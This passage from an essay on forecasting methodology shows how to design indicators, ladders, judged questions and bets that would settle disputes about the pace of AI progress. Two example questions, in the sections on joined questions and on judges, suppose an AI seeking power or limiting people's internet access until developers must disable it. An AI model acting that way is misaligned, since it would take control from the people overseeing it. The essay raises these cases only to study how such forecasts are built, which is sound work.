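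A better version of the question would therefore be: "On 31 March 2028, will Epoch AI's public index show the best model released by the end of 2027 ahead of the best model released by the end of 2026 by at least 1.25 times the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5?" The three extra months give Epoch AI time to test models released in December. The question specifies the public index because Anthropic calculates its own version with internal benchmarks, according to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a third-party summary. The two sides would also need to define a pause, for instance as two of the three leading companies announcing that they have stopped training their best models for at least three months. A named judge would decide whether a pause had happened and what to do if Epoch AI stopped publishing the index.

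### Several indicators at once

One index is too little evidence to settle a dispute this large, so Karger and colleagues recommend clusters of indicators that each relate closely to the long-run outcome but little to each other. Suppose each of three indicators has a 60% chance of a yes on the fast view and 20% on the slow view, so that each yes has a likelihood ratio of 3. If all three come out yes, the ratios multiply to 27, and the neutral reader's probability for the fast view rises from 30% to 92%.

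This multiplication is valid only if the indicators are independent given each view. Someone who already knew that the slow view was true would then learn nothing about the second indicator from the first, and the same goes for the fast view. The indicators should still be related for the neutral reader, because she doesn't know which view is true. After one yes, she should raise her probability of a second from 32% to 42.5%, because the first yes made the fast view more likely.

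Three indicators provide much weaker evidence if they share a common cause. Suppose there is a 50% chance that all three follow the supply of computing power and so resolve the same way, and a 50% chance that they are independent. The probability of three yeses is then 40.8% on the fast view and 10.4% on the slow view. The combined ratio is 3.9 instead of 27, and the neutral reader moves to only 63%.

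It helps to choose indicators that could mislead for different reasons. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents complete real research tasks on their own. For tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, the estimate rose from 13% in March to 35% in October. This measure is closer to what is in dispute than a benchmark score is, but OpenAI grades its own systems and could stop publishing the results. The average also depends on which tasks are included, since agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs and 25% of those that involved writing code for running finished models.

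Epoch AI has a smaller test that outsiders run. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees, although two of the six top the index. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI handling far shorter research tasks than benchmark trends imply, and that the gap is growing. If he is right, the index could rise by 25 points in 2027 while these two indicators barely move. A cluster that includes all three would reveal this, but a cluster of three benchmark scores would probably miss it because the scores would rise together.

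To compare candidate questions, Karger and colleagues propose an "Evidence Ratio". Several forecasters estimate the probability of the distant outcome after a yes and after a no, and then:

Evidence Ratio = gap between the two average estimates / typical spread among forecasters within each answer

In one example, the forecast for explosive economic growth is 15% whether or not the Red Sox win the World Series, so the ratio is zero. If the average forecast were 10% under one answer to a better question and 45% under the other, and forecasters typically differed by 10 points within each answer, the ratio would be 35/10, or 3.5. Questions score higher when people agree on what they mean. But unlike the value of information, the ratio doesn't account for how likely a yes is.

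### Ladders

A single threshold also wastes information. If the index rises by 24 points, the answer is no, just as it would be after a rise of 5. The two sides can avoid this by giving probabilities for several bands:

| Rise in 2027 | Fast view | Slow view | Neutral reader's new estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 15 points | 15% | 50% | 11% |
| 15 to under 25 | 25% | 40% | 21% |
| 25 to under 35 | 35% | 9% | 63% |
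| 35 or more | 25% | 1% | 91% |

The totals on either side of 25 are the same as before, but an unusually large rise now counts for much more than one that barely passes. A reader should use only the ratio for the band where the result falls, because multiplying the ratios for "at least 25" and "at least 35" would count the same rise twice.

A ladder can also have a rung for each year, which helps distinguish a one-off improvement from a self-reinforcing one, since the two can look the same for a year. In nostalgebraist's account, each company's rate of improvement roughly doubled once and then stayed about constant. A new training method might similarly raise the index by 25 points in 2027 and by another 25 in 2028. If AI research is speeding itself up, the rate should keep increasing, perhaps to 35 points in 2028 and 50 in 2029. The fast side could commit to those figures now. If its 2027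 prediction came true but the rate then stayed the same for two years, that would count partly against it.

### Questions joined by "and" or "or"

Adding a second condition with "and" can rule out an unwanted explanation. The two sides might ask whether the index will rise by 25 points and the computing capacity added each quarter will less than triple over the year. Suppose the second condition lowers the probability of a yes from 60% to 45% on the fast view and from 10% to 4% on the slow view. A yes would then raise the neutral reader's probability for the fast view to 83% instead of 72%. But she would see only a 16% chance of a yes, down from 25%, and a no would lower her probability for the fast view to 20% instead of 16%, because a boom in computing power might have caused the no.

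Joining conditions with "or" suits an event that could happen in many ways. McCaslin and colleagues did this in their question about AI locking people out of parts of their own lives. A yes to such a question tends to mean that the easiest condition was met. One of their conditions is that AI systems limit enough people's internet access. If a government could meet it by automating an ordinary shutdown, most yes answers might come from that and would be little evidence of AI taking control.

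Where possible, the two sides should also ask about each part of a joined question separately. The separate answers settle the joined question and also show how each part turned out, which a single yes or no can't do.

### Judges for what nobody can measure

Some important claims, such as the claim that AI is doing most of the research at a company, have no published number to check them against. The two sides can sometimes replace a judgement with an observable action. One question from McCaslin and colleagues asks whether, by 2050, developers will have to try to disable or destroy an AI, at a cost of more than $5 million, after it seeks power. The cost threshold helps show that the incident was serious, since a company is unlikely to spend that much on a false alarm.

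Otherwise the two sides need judges. Each side could choose one, and those two could choose a third. All three should know in advance which question they will answer and what evidence they will see. The wording is also worth testing on ten invented cases before anyone makes a forecast. If the judges disagree about four of the ten, the wording isn't ready.

Even occasional errors by the judges weaken the evidence considerably. Suppose each judge is right 80% of the time and they err independently. A majority of three is then right about 90% of the time. If the true answer has a 60% chance of being yes on the fast view and a 10% chance on the slow view, the panel will say yes about 58% of the time on the fast view and 18% on the slow view. The likelihood ratio falls from 6 to 3.2. With only one judge it would be 2.2, and adding judges who share the same mistake wouldn't help.

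The judges also need access to the evidence. From August to October 2026, METR's staff examined how much AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic. *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, published by uncutnews.ch, reproduces METR's report in German. In this version, METR writes that Anthropic redacted much of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine the evidence. Outsiders therefore have to rely heavily on METR's judgement. Two people who wanted to settle a question with such a report would have to agree to accept its conclusion before they knew what it was.

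### What does money add?

A bet forces both sides to agree on the wording, and it makes a careless forecast expensive. Suppose the supporter thinks the index question has a 50% chance of resolving yes, and the sceptic thinks it has a 12.5% chance. She pays him $31 now, and he will pay her $100 if the answer is yes. She expects to gain $19 and he expects to gain $18.50. But an observer learns only that her probability is probably above 31% and his is probably below it.

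They would reveal more by betting on their Brier scores. Each writes down a probability without seeing the other's. After the result, the person with the worse score pays the other $1,000 times the difference. If the supporter says 50% and the sceptic says 12.5%, the sceptic pays $516 after a yes and the supporter pays $234 after a no. Each expects to gain about $141. Because the Brier score is strictly proper, neither can expect to do better by giving a probability they don't believe.

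People may also bet money on outcomes they don't expect. An engineer whose savings are in AI shares might bet on slow progress as insurance, even if he expects fast progress. A rich person can risk $1,000 just to make a point. Someone at an AI company might be able to affect the result by holding back a model until January 2028.

An ordinary bet on catastrophe fails because the winner can't collect, but the sceptic can pay in advance. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100. Yudkowsky agreed to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI had not ended the world by the start of 2030. Suppose someone receives S now and must repay R after T years if the world survives. If her probability of catastrophe is q and money earns interest at a rate r above inflation, she gains on average when:

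(1 − q) × R < S × (1 + r)^T

At 2% interest, the terms of the Caplan bet favour anyone who gives a catastrophe by 2030 more than a 35% chance.

But the arrangement is also a loan. Doubling the money in 13 years amounts to interest of about 5.5% a year above inflation. Someone who would otherwise borrow at a higher rate should accept these terms even if she thinks a catastrophe is impossible, so accepting them doesn't prove she is worried. The sceptic also has to trust her to repay. He could ask her to lock away $200 as security, but he paid her early so that she could spend the money before the catastrophe she expects, and the security would prevent that.
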